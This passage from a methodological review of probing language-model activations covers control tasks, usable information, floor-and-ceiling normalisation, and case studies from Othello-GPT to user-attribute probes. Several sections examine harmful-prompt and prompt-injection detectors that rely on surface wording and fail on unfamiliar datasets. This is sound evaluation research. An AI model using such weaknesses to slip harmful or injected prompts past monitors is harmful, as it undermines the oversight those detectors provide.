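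The control score also depends on the representation. The same kind of linear probe was 65.2% accurate on random tags at ELMo's second layer, where words are harder to identify, and 75.7% accurate on an untrained LSTM. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, was 74.5% accurate on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective method tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether control accuracy measures only what the probe itself can learn.

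Even a perfect measure of memorisation wouldn't detect a confound. If every harmful prompt ends with a question mark, a probe can learn that rule without memorising anything. The confound raises the probe's score on the real task but not on the control task, so it increases selectivity.

Shuffling the labels of whole texts also can't show which cue a probe has used. In *From Encoding to Generation*, a probe trained on shuffled labels was 10.6% accurate, almost exactly chance, even though word counts alone predicted the real labels with 54.6% accuracy.

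Researchers can design a control to test for a particular nuisance variable. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's reasoning would succeed. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved the link between position and success but removed any other link between the states and their labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. In a dataset of prompts, one could similarly shuffle labels within each source or length band, provided each group contains both labels.

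### Usable information

A model computes its activations from the text, so they can't have more mutual information with the label than the text does. If every text has a different hidden state, they have the same amount. Activations can still be more informative to a linear probe, because mutual information doesn't measure how easily the probe can use the information. For example, numbering the texts would also preserve all the information, but the numbers would be useless to a linear probe.

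Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore defined information relative to a set of allowed classifiers, V. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the decrypted one, but only the decrypted one is useful to a reader with limited computing power. The uncertainty that remains about label Y given input X is

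H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(y | x),

where f(y | x) is the probability that classifier f gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit and a probability of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits. The usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y) is the uncertainty without any input.

In the earlier example, source and format determined the label through an exclusive-or. Together they had 1 bit of mutual information with the label, but the information usable by a linear classifier was 0 bits. If a language model computes an extra feature that marks questions from source A, a linear classifier given all three features can predict every label, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same general point about representations that encode a label in a highly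 nonlinear form.

### Conditional probing

The obvious way to use an input-layer probe is to subtract its score from that of a deeper probe. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, show that this can be misleading if the two probes are good at different examples. They instead train one probe on the baseline features B alone, and another on B and the activations A together. The difference estimates the usable information that the activations add:

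I_V(A → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, A).

Suppose a dataset has 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts. In 800 of them, the words alone determine the label. The other 200 use the same words in both classes, and only the context determines whether they are harmful. Under the best baseline probe, the remaining uncertainty about the label is zero for each of the 800 prompts and 1 bit for each of the 200, so H_V(Y | B) is 0.2 bits and the baseline provides 0.8 bits of usable information. How much of the remaining 0.2 bits the activations provide depends on what they encode.

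| What the activations encode | Activations alone (bits) | Activations minus baseline | Added to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vocabulary cue only | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| The context cue only | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Both cues | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the middle row, subtraction makes the activations look worse than a list of words, even though they contain the label information for exactly the prompts where the words don't. Conditional probing measures this added information.

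Hewitt and colleagues used the embedding layer as the baseline for five tasks. On ELMo, subtracting the baseline gave 0.20 bits of usable information about broad parts of speech in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the apparent decline. On RoBERTa, the apparent decay of part-of-speech information in later layers was limited to the portion already available from the embeddings. Conditioning did not change the pattern across layers for named entities or sentiment.

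In theory, conditional probing can't give a lower value than subtraction, because the best probe can ignore inputs it doesn't need. However, the published estimates for sentiment in ELMo's first layer are 0.17 bits with conditioning and 0.18 with subtraction. The difference is small, but overfitting could be much worse with a few hundred prompts and 8,192 inputs. It may then be better to replace the baseline features with a single number, the score each text gets from a baseline classifier trained on the other folds.

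The result also depends on what the baseline contains. If B is only an average embedding, a cue in a two-word phrase would count as new information in the activations. Adding word pairs, surface statistics and metadata to B prevents this. Since conditional probing requires activations, only the baseline half of the comparison belongs in the audit.

### Vocabulary cues in the middle layers

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt that probing a layer where individual words are hard to recover would avoid vocabulary cues. They trained linear probes to identify each token from its own hidden state in models including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle, then rose partway back before falling again near the end.

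They also tested whether similar wording distorted the distances between texts. Each test had a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that shared many of the sentence's words but had a different meaning. A layer passed if the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Failures were most common in the same middle layers where tokens were hardest to identify. Later layers had fewer failures, but still had some. Even models trained to measure semantic similarity performed poorly when the distractor changed only an attribute or a relation.

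These findings are compatible because identifying a token is much harder than using a vocabulary cue. A layer might lose the difference between "bomb" and "grenade" but still represent that the prompt contains a weapon word. Grammatical cues can persist into even deeper layers. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the accuracy of probes for a word's dictionary form fell with depth, from 0.95 to 0.25 in Turkish. The accuracy of probes for English inflection, such as tense or number, stayed between about 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer. If the harmful prompts in a dataset are mostly in the past tense, a probe could probably detect that at any depth.

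Rizwan and colleagues measured distances that use the whole vector, whereas a trained probe can ignore directions that don't help, so a given probe in the middle layers may not rely on vocabulary. Their results still make it risky to assume that it doesn't, even when the exact words are hard to decode.

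## Comparing a probe's score with what the text already gives away

An AUROC of 0.95 for a probe means much more if the best text baseline on the same dataset scores 0.55 than if it scores 0.93.

Garg expresses this comparison as a formula and applies it to four well-known probing studies. An independent researcher working alone, he released the paper as a preprint in October 2026. He used coding agents for the analysis and says he checked their output.

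### Floor, ceiling and headroom

The floor is the best score attainable from a restricted set of inputs, such as the words of a prompt without their order. The ceiling is the best score attainable from the full input. The headroom is the difference between them, and the normalised score is the share of it that a probe recovers:

normalised score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

When the ceiling is 1, a probe that scores 0.95 covers 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling (0.40/0.45) if the floor is 0.55, but only 29% (0.02/0.07) if the floor is 0.93.

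Garg uses accuracy for labels and R² for numbers such as latitudes. R² is the share of a target's variance that a prediction explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the mean, and negative for anything worse. If T is the target and O the restricted input, the floor is

1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T),

where the fraction is the share of the variance that remains once O is known. The ceiling has the same formula with the full input in place of O. A probe can't beat the ceiling, because the model computes its activations from the input. It can score below the floor, though, despite the name.

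Headroom can disappear when nearly every harmful prompt contains an alarming word, because this raises the floor towards the ceiling. It can also disappear when the label depends on something the text doesn't reveal, such as the user's intent, which lowers the ceiling.

When the ceiling on a probe's score falls, a good representation can look bad. Garg trained small transformers to combine simulated studies of a single effect. Each study came with its sampling variance, but the models had to infer how much the true effects varied between studies. He probed for the studies' total precision, which depends on both kinds of variance. Because he had designed the simulation, he could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly.

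After the switch to noisier studies, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the gap between floor and ceiling before the switch and 82% after it, so the data had become less informative and the representation was about as good as before. Under conditional probing, which has no ceiling, the gain from the activations fell by about half. A researcher who tests a probe on a second dataset therefore needs a floor and a ceiling for that dataset too.

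### The Othello board and the choice of floor

The floor depends on which inputs count as simple, and that choice can reverse a conclusion. In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on sequences of moves, then probed its activations for the state of each square (black, white or empty).

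Garg refitted these probes and compared them with three floors, each of which includes the inputs of the one before.

| Inputs added to the floor | Floor accuracy | Headroom recovered by linear probe (accuracy 0.74) | Headroom recovered by nonlinear probe (accuracy 0.89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 33% | 72% |
| Whether one of the last four moves was on the square, and distance to the last move | 0.66 | 24% | 68% |
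| Whether anyone has played on the square, who did, and how long ago | 0.80 | −30% | 45% |

A researcher who had already seen the 0.74 could correctly report either that the linear probe recovers a third of the headroom or that it falls below the floor. Researchers therefore have to choose the restricted input based on the research question, before anyone sees a probe score. If the question is whether the model tracks flips, the third floor is the right one, because it describes the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. Garg chose his floors after the probe scores in the four studies were published, so readers can't verify that the scores didn't influence him.

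A nested sequence like this one helps when no single floor is clearly right, but the choice of floor doesn't always matter. In Garg's analysis of a chemistry model, adding molecular shape and electrical properties to a list of atoms raised the floor for one energy level from 0.38 to only 0.39, and the normalised score barely changed. For text, Kazei's baselines form a natural sequence from surface features to subject domain to difficulty category.

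The normalised score of −30% is partly a result of how Garg fitted the classifiers. Garg trained the boosted trees used for the floor on all the squares together, but trained each linear probe on about 4,700 positions of one square. With linear classifiers for both, the floor was 0.76 and the normalised score was −7%. Adding the activations to the disc placements lowered accuracy by only 0.001, so the conclusion about the linear probe still holds.

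The 45% for the nonlinear probe is less certain. Li and colleagues had more training data, and their best nonlinear probe was 98.3% accurate, which would be about 91% of the headroom above a floor of 80%. This comparison is rough because 53% of the squares in their data were empty, while the most common state in Garg's data accounts for only 46%. Li and colleagues' best linear probe was 79.6% accurate, about level with the floor, and they described their linear results as poor.

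Changing the labels made more difference than changing the floor. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) labelled each disc as belonging to either the player about to move or the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe in Garg's analysis reached 99% accuracy against a floor of 81%, recovering 92% of the headroom.

The color and ownership labels are related by an exclusive-or. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if neither is true. A linear probe can't compute this from separate features for ownership and turn. Othello-GPT had therefore computed the board state, including the flips, even though the linear probe for black and white scored below the floor.

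### Place coordinates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran news headlines and the names of places, people and artworks through Llama-2 models, then trained linear probes to predict each place's coordinates or each other item's date. Garg's floor for these probes uses only the name's spelling, represented by counts of every sequence of two to four characters. He kept the original training and test sets. When he refitted one of the probes, he got an R² of 0.218, compared with the published 0.219.

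| Dataset | Floor R² (95% interval) | Probe R², 7B and 70B models | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.88, 0.91 | 70%, 77% |
| US places | 0.46 (0.44–0.48) | 0.80, 0.86 | 63%, 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 (0.29–0.37) | 0.22, 0.36 | −17%, 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 (0.59–0.62) | 0.79, 0.83 | 46%, 58% |
| Entertainment | 0.16 (0.05–0.28) | 0.79, 0.89 | 75%, 86% |
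| Headlines | 0.45 (0.43–0.47) | 0.56, 0.75 | 21%, 54% |

For New York, the smaller model's probe scores below the floor and the larger model's scores within the floor's interval. Many of the names contain a borough or a number, which may be all that the probes detected. The larger model may score better only because it is better at using boroughs and numbers. Gurnee and Tegmark thought its better score might mean that large enough models could form detailed maps of cities, but their own check gives little support for this. When they left a whole borough out of training, the probe's error there was 0.43 to 0.47, where random guessing gives 0.5.

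The floor also depends on the split. It may be low for entertainment because all of a creator's works are on the same side of the split, so the spelling of titles on one side helps little in predicting the dates of titles on the other.

These spelling floors don't quite fit the formal definition. Character sequences contain nearly all the information in a name, so the best possible predictor could do about as well from them as from the name itself, leaving almost no headroom. Garg instead measures how much his classifiers can learn from the probe's training examples. A classifier can't locate Nairobi if the word wasn't in its training examples, whereas Llama-2's training data may mention the city thousands of times. The 70% for world places shows that the model adds information of this kind, but not how it organises that information.

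Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that a probe could build a map from features that only encode which country a place is in, by weighting each country's feature by that country's latitude. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) calculated that predicting the average coordinates of the correct country for every place gives an R² of 0.96. This is higher than either Llama-2 probe's score, so both probes are below the floor if the restricted input is the country.

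The probe's predictions may still contain information that the country doesn't provide. Within countries, the predictions from Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.35 with true latitude, while country averages can't rank places within a country. This information adds little to R² because almost all the variation in latitude is between countries.

Barenholtz also replaced the activations with static word vectors, which are the same wherever a word appears. Averaging the vectors of the words in each name gave an R² between 0.50 and 0.59, not far from the spelling floor. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, such as the one about a town, reached 0.79. Llama-2-7B recovers only about half of the headroom above that floor. The article vectors have an advantage because the right town is already identified, while the model has to infer it from the name. They are therefore a good floor for testing whether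 word associations could explain the result, but too strong a floor for testing whether the names give away the answer.

### True and false statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. Garg computed floors for 11 of their datasets from words, word pairs and character sequences. Most were close to 50%, but two datasets that compare numbers had floors of 99% and 97%.

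A statement in these datasets might be "Ninety-one is larger than sixty-two". A linear classifier can learn to predict that a statement is true when the first number is high and the second is low. This is close to comparing the numbers, so even a carefully built dataset can have a high floor. With a floor this high, a probe's 99% accuracy on the same data is no evidence of a general representation of truth.

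The same probes did much better on a test with more headroom. Marks and Tegmark trained them on the two number datasets and tested them on Spanish–English translations, where they were 97% accurate. A text classifier trained on the same datasets was 49% accurate, so the probes recovered 94% of the headroom. The probes had learned something general, which their scores on the number datasets alone couldn't show.

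The formula gives misleading scores when a cue reverses between datasets. A text classifier trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, so the floor was 0%. The probe from the 13-billion-parameter model was 7% accurate. Its normalised score would be 7% of the headroom, although it did far worse than guessing. Garg therefore doesn't normalise scores when the floor is well below chance. This rule also excludes one test on negated statements.

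Some of the floors near 50% may be too low. Garg split each dataset at random, and his floor for statements about cities was 46%. If the statements come in true–false pairs, the random split may have lowered this floor, as in the Bokaro example.

### User attributes

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, probed Llama-2-Chat for the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status of its users. Their reading probes used activations taken after they had prompted the model about the user. Their control probes, which they used to steer the model, used activations from the end of the user's message. Language models played the users, and Garg trained his text classifiers on the same conversations.

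| Attribute | Floor accuracy (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe | Headroom recovered by reading probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 11% |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 27% |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | −24% |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 14% |

Every reading probe scores within the floor's interval, and every control probe scores below the floor. Classifiers that saw only the user's messages did about as well as those that saw the whole conversation, so the cues must be in what the simulated users wrote.

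Some of the cues may be patterns in how the model wrote the conversations. Classifiers trained on users played by GPT-3.5 were less accurate on users played by Llama-2-Chat, scoring 88% for age and 90% for socioeconomic status. Classifiers trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's users scored 93% and 97%. For gender, the two accuracies were 76% and 77%, so the weak result there has little to do with the change of model.

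The simulated users were supposed to reveal their attributes, so even if the model understood the conversations perfectly, a probe could barely beat a classifier that sees only the text. The published accuracies therefore can't show whether Llama-2-Chat represents its users. Testing this would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

### How errors affect the normalised score

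The normalised score is divided by the headroom, so when the headroom is small, slight errors in the raw scores become large errors in the normalised one. The gender probe's 27% could be anywhere from 0% to 45%, depending on where the floor lies in its 95% interval. The sycophancy probes of Baez and colleagues have the same problem. For giving in on facts, Gemma's probe beat its text baseline by 0.01 and Llama's by 0.03. With a ceiling of 1, Gemma's probe recovers 33% of the headroom and Llama's 25%, so the smaller and less certain gap gives the higher normalised score. In such cases it is better to compare the raw scores, as Garg does for user attributes.

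Underestimating the floor inflates the normalised score. Barenholtz re-examined a study that used the activations of 25 language models to separate descriptions of pain from matched controls, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 1.00. Keyword baselines had reached at most 0.73, and a review had concluded that vocabulary didn't explain the separation, but averages of static word vectors reached 0.88. Raising the floor from 0.73 to 0.88 reduces the recovered headroom for the model at 0.91 from 67% to about 25%. An undertrained text classifier also underestimates the floor.

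When the probe scores above the floor, an underestimated ceiling also inflates the normalised score, and an overestimated one lowers it. For Othello the ceiling is 1, because the moves determine the board. For the other three studies Garg couldn't estimate the ceiling, since locating a city or checking a fact takes knowledge that the training examples don't contain, so he set it to 1. If the best attainable R² for world places were 0.95, the smaller model's probe would recover 79% of the headroom instead of 70%. His floors may be too low and his ceilings too high. These errors push the normalised score in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel. He treats the normalised scores for these studies as approximate.

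Researchers can also avoid the ceiling by reporting only the difference between the probe and the baseline. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which probes for upcoming events in stories, subtracts the better of two text-based scores from the probe's score. It claims an advantage only if the probe significantly beats both after correction for multiple tests. The text classifiers receive the story up to the character where the probe reads its activations. Even then, the claim is limited to these classifiers, since a better one might extract the same information from the text.

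## Datasets that failed the checks and how their probes generalised

A flag shows that a dataset contains a cue to the label. Researchers have to test the probe on data where the cue is missing or predicts the opposite label to find out whether the probe depends on it. Wang and colleagues both checked the dataset and tested the probe in this way for harmful prompts, as did Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, for a pool of 18 datasets of malicious and ordinary prompts. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined benchmarks for detecting which texts a model saw in training. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, probed for what a user's request would require of a software tool, and then tried queries with misleading wording.

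| Study | Check and its score | Score on similar data | Score on new data | When the check was run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Naive Bayes on word sequences, 84–100% accuracy | Over 98% accuracy | 0–43% of harmful prompts flagged | After the failure |
| Fomin | Classifier for the source dataset, 96.6% accuracy | AUROC 0.996 | AUROC 0.912 | After the failure |
| Das and colleagues | Text-only classifiers, ahead of the best attack on all eight benchmarks | Varies by benchmark | Some attacks fail without a time gap | After the attacks were published |
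| Choo and colleagues | Word counts, 83% accuracy | 94% accuracy | 60% on misleading queries | In the same study |

### Harmful prompts from unfamiliar collections

For their tests on new data, Wang and colleagues trained probes on ordinary instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They used seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They tested the probes on Dolly, which contains only benign prompts, and on HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful ones.

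| Accuracy across seven models (%) | Trained with BeaverTailsEval | Trained with ForbiddenQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the same collections | 99.2–100 | 98.8–99.4 |
| Dolly (benign) | 79.2–87.6 | 89.0–95.2 |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 10.5–30.5 | 0–7.5 |
| AdvBench (harmful) | 12.1–43.4 | 0.4–15.2 |

Larger models didn't solve the problem. With ForbiddenQuestions, the probe on Llama-3.1-70B caught 0.5% of HarmBench, compared with 7.5% for the 8B model.

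These results prompted the researchers to try naive Bayes on single words, word pairs and word triples. For most combinations of datasets, it was over 95% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections. They infer that the probes rely on similar surface patterns, but equal scores can come from different cues. The paper reports no naive Bayes scores on HarmBench or AdvBench. If naive Bayes had missed the same prompts there as the probes, the case for shared cues would be much stronger.

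The next, more direct experiment used GPT-4o to replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts were 98.6% to 100% accurate on originals but only 8% to 37% accurate on the cleaned versions. The paper is inconsistent about which label counts as correct for a cleaned prompt, but its later explanation makes sense only if the correct label is "benign". On that reading, the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the cleaned prompts as harmful.

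Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, and probe accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%. They conclude that the probes had been responding to the phrasing typical of harmful collections. The results on the cleaned prompts support this well. The paraphrase results add less evidence, because these probes seem to label most unfamiliar text benign, whether it comes from Dolly or AdvBench, and paraphrasing also makes a prompt unfamiliar. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts would have been a useful control, because only a probe that detected harm, rather than phrasing, would still flag them.

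Which phrasing mattered is less clear. Question form is unlikely to be the whole explanation. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while a typical AdvBench prompt is an instruction, such as a request to suggest ways of obtaining firearms illegally, so a probe that had learned to flag questions would miss AdvBench. But it would also flag the questions in Dolly, such as one about the difference between hardwood and softwood, and the probes labelled about nine in ten Dolly prompts benign. Vocabulary had some effect too, since the probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which contain words like "kill".

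A first-layer probe would have given an early warning. For three models trained with BeaverTailsEval, first-layer probes were 94.2% to 97.9% accurate on the original collections, and later layers added only 1.6 to 5.4 points. The probes needed very little of the model's processing to separate the two collections, whether "first layer" means the embedding table or the first block's output. On AdvBench, first-layer probes caught 23% to 33% of the prompts and last-layer probes caught 34% to 43%, so using the last layer helped a little but did not fix the failure.

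Changing the classifier didn't fix the poor generalisation. On Gemma-3-4B, logistic regression and a small neural network both had 99% accuracy on the original data and fell to between 23% and 30% on cleaned prompts. Probes on base models, which have had no safety training, failed about as badly as probes on instruction-tuned ones.

Three of the models could recognise harmful prompts when the researchers asked them whether a prompt was safe, with at least 96.5% accuracy on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The probes could succeed on their training data without using the information behind those answers.

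### Threshold shift and loss of ranking

The very low scores on HarmBench and AdvBench are easy to misread because each test set has only one class. Accuracy on HarmBench is just the share of its prompts that score above the probe's threshold.

Suppose a probe gives harmful training prompts a score of about 3 and benign ones about −3, with the threshold at 0. On new data, all the scores might fall by 4, to about −1 for harmful prompts and −7 for benign ones. The probe then flags none of the harmful prompts, so its accuracy on them is 0%, but its AUROC is still 1, and moving the threshold to −4 restores perfect accuracy. If harmful and benign prompts instead both score around −3, accuracy on the harmful prompts is also 0%, but the AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate them.

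Two single-class sets scored with the same threshold at least put limits on the AUROC. Let t be the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags and f the share of benign prompts that it flags. Every pair with a flagged harmful prompt and an unflagged benign one is in the right order, and these make up t(1 − f) of all pairs. Every pair with an unflagged harmful prompt and a flagged benign one is in the wrong order, and these make up f(1 − t). The order of the remaining pairs is unknown, so

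t(1 − f) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − t).

The probe on Qwen2.5-14B, trained with BeaverTailsEval, flagged 43.4% of AdvBench and 16% of Dolly. Given those rates, its AUROC on these prompts could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.91. The published accuracy could therefore come from a probe that only needs a new threshold or from one that ranks prompts worse than chance.

A simple shift in scores cannot explain some of the other results. The probe on Gemma-3-27B, trained with ForbiddenQuestions, flagged 10.2% of Dolly and none of HarmBench. The flagged Dolly prompts, which are benign, all scored higher than every HarmBench prompt, so any threshold low enough to catch a single HarmBench prompt would also flag at least a tenth of Dolly. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training collection, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench, so these probes had lost at least part of their ability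 to rank harmful prompts above benign ones.

Computing an AUROC across Dolly and HarmBench would remove the dependence on the threshold, but it would bring back the source confound. A better test set has both classes from the same source.

### Holding out whole datasets

Fomin's design separates some of these effects. His 105,000 prompts include direct requests for harmful content, attempts to get around safety training, and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material an AI agent processes, such as an email. The benign prompts come from sources such as Dolly and the Enron email archive. He trained a logistic regression on last-layer activations from Llama-3.1-8B, taken at the end of the user's message.

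The classifier's AUROC was 0.996 with five random folds and 0.912 with leave-one-dataset-out testing. The second method is grouped cross-validation with the dataset as the split unit. The classifier trains on every dataset but one and scores the one left out, repeating this for each dataset, and the AUROC is computed over all the held-out scores. Two password-extraction datasets had identical system prompts and were merged, which left 17 datasets.

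| Model | Random folds | Whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

To explain the gap, Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which dataset each prompt came from. It was 89.1% accurate on the activations the probe used, and 96.6% accurate on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of mostly zero values. Chance accuracy for 18 datasets is 5.6%.

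This check needs activations, so it isn't a data audit, although a word-count classifier could be trained on the same task. The check's high score is less alarming than it looks. Emails differ from trivia questions, and a classifier could identify the sources in almost any pooled collection, but the source is a confound only if it predicts the label.

In this benchmark, a prompt's source dataset largely predicts its label. Six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign. From the published counts, guessing the more common label in each dataset gives about 90% accuracy, and scoring every prompt by the malicious share of its dataset gives an AUROC of about 0.97. The probe's AUROC of 0.996 is only slightly higher. Calculating these baselines requires only each prompt's source and label, so it could have been done before running the language model.

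The source can't explain the whole gap, though, because the gap persisted in datasets with both malicious and benign prompts. Four of the six datasets in the pool with official test splits contain both.

| Dataset | Malicious share of the pool's prompts (%) | Accuracy on its own test split (%) | Accuracy when held out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100 | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Enron | 0 | 99.2 | 82.6 |
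| Jayavibhav | 50 | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| Qualifire | 40 | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| Deepset | 37 | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| Safeguard | 30 | 97.9 | 96.7 |

Half of the Jayavibhav prompts are labelled malicious, so recognising the dataset doesn't help a probe predict the label. Yet the probe was 94.5% accurate when its training data included other Jayavibhav prompts and 69.1% accurate when it didn't. Across five mixed datasets, excluding BIPIA because it is 95% malicious, accuracy was on average 12.5 points higher on random folds than on held-out datasets. The probe must have learned something specific to each dataset, such as its templates or its most common kinds of attack. It may also have learned what the dataset's builders meant by "malicious". If two teams label borderline prompts differently, a probe trained on one team's labels will be less accurate on the other's, even if it doesn't rely on any confound.

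Fomin goes a little too far in taking the mixed datasets as confirmation that single-class datasets don't drive the gap, because the classifier he tested on Jayavibhav had still trained on 11 single-class datasets. It could have learned to label anything formatted like one of the malicious sources as malicious, and applied that rule to Jayavibhav. Training only on mixed datasets would show how much this contributes to the gap.

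The drop in pooled AUROC also reflects both worse ranking within datasets and shifts in the best threshold between them. A different classifier scores each held-out dataset, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 for BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 for Jayavibhav. Within single datasets that contain both classes, where one classifier scores every example, AUROC ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on Safeguard. The pooled figure of 0.912 therefore obscures the fact that ranking was nearly intact on Safeguard but mostly lost on BIPIA.

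Holding out a single dataset can be too lenient a test when a similar one stays in training. With AdvBench held out, Fomin's classifier caught 90.8% of it, while the probes of Wang and colleagues on the same model caught at most 41.7%. More varied training data probably helped, but the classifier had also trained on HarmBench, which resembles AdvBench. When Fomin held out both, average accuracy on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. He also found exact duplicates across datasets (10.5%, all benign), which leave-one-dataset-out testing doesn't remove.

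He then removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the source dataset. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by an average of 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made practically no difference. The change ranged from a gain of 21.4 points on a set of email injections to a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent, whose attacks sit inside the output of software tools. Removing the identifying directions should have helped if the probe had been using them only as a shortcut, so some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to detect its attacks. This makes sense for InjecAgent, since tool output is both a peculiarity of that dataset and a place where injections really occur.

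Fomin also removed the individual features that looked like shortcuts, but the AUROC changed by only 0.001, so he doesn't claim that those features cause the gap. The source classifier shows that a shortcut was available, and the probe generalised poorly to the held-out datasets, but no experiment in the study firmly links the two.

In a later study, *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found a similar gap using a larger pool of 29 datasets and five kinds of probe. Holding out whole datasets lowered AUROC from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, and accuracy from over 99% to between 77% and 81%. The gap remained even when probes combined activations from the whole message.

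### Benchmarks for membership inference

Membership inference had a similar problem a few years earlier. A membership-inference attack tries to determine whether a model was trained on a particular text, usually from how the model responds to it. These attacks aren't strictly probes, but with them too it can be unclear whether a score comes from the model or from the text.

Researchers often lacked a random sample of texts that a model could have seen but hadn't, so they assembled a set of unseen texts afterwards. WikiMIA used Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as members and pages about events after the start of 2023 as non-members. Das and colleagues predicted membership without querying the model, using methods such as word counts, lists of rare phrases and date searches. The table gives either AUROC or the share of members found at a fixed false positive rate.

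| Benchmark | Measure | Best published attack (%) | Text only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false alarms | 43.2 | 94.7 |
| BookMIA | AUROC | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUROC | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 74.5 | 75.3 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Members found at 1% false alarms | 5.9 | 10.6 |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5 | 2.7 |
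| LAION-MI | Members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| Project Gutenberg | Members found at 1% false alarms | 18.8 | 55.1 |

On WikiMIA, checking only whether a page mentioned a date from 2023 or later identified 52.3% of the members and beat the best attack.

Several of these benchmarks were attempts to remove confounds. The Gutenberg benchmark matched members and non-members on publication date, but Project Gutenberg had meanwhile changed the web links in its prefaces from ".htm" to ".html". Even without the prefaces, 16.6% of the members could be identified from the text alone. In the arXiv benchmark with neighbouring months, papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting command from the template of a conference with a March deadline.

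LAION-MI, a benchmark of image captions, retained a cue despite a careful check. Its builders trained a classifier to tell members from non-members and kept a subset on which the two were hard to distinguish on average. But the non-members' captions had passed through a translation program that never produced certain characters, such as non-breaking spaces. Each of these characters appears in well under 1% of the members, so they barely affect an average. Finding 8.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate adds only about 0.04 to an AUROC of 0.5, a difference that an audit of a few hundred texts would miss. If a probe will be judged by its most confident predictions, the audit should use the same measure.

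Some of the margins are too small to mean much, and one depends on how the data is split. When Das and colleagues kept all of each author's books on the same side of the split, the word counter's AUROC on BookMIA fell from 91.4% to 80.3%, below the attack's 88.0%.

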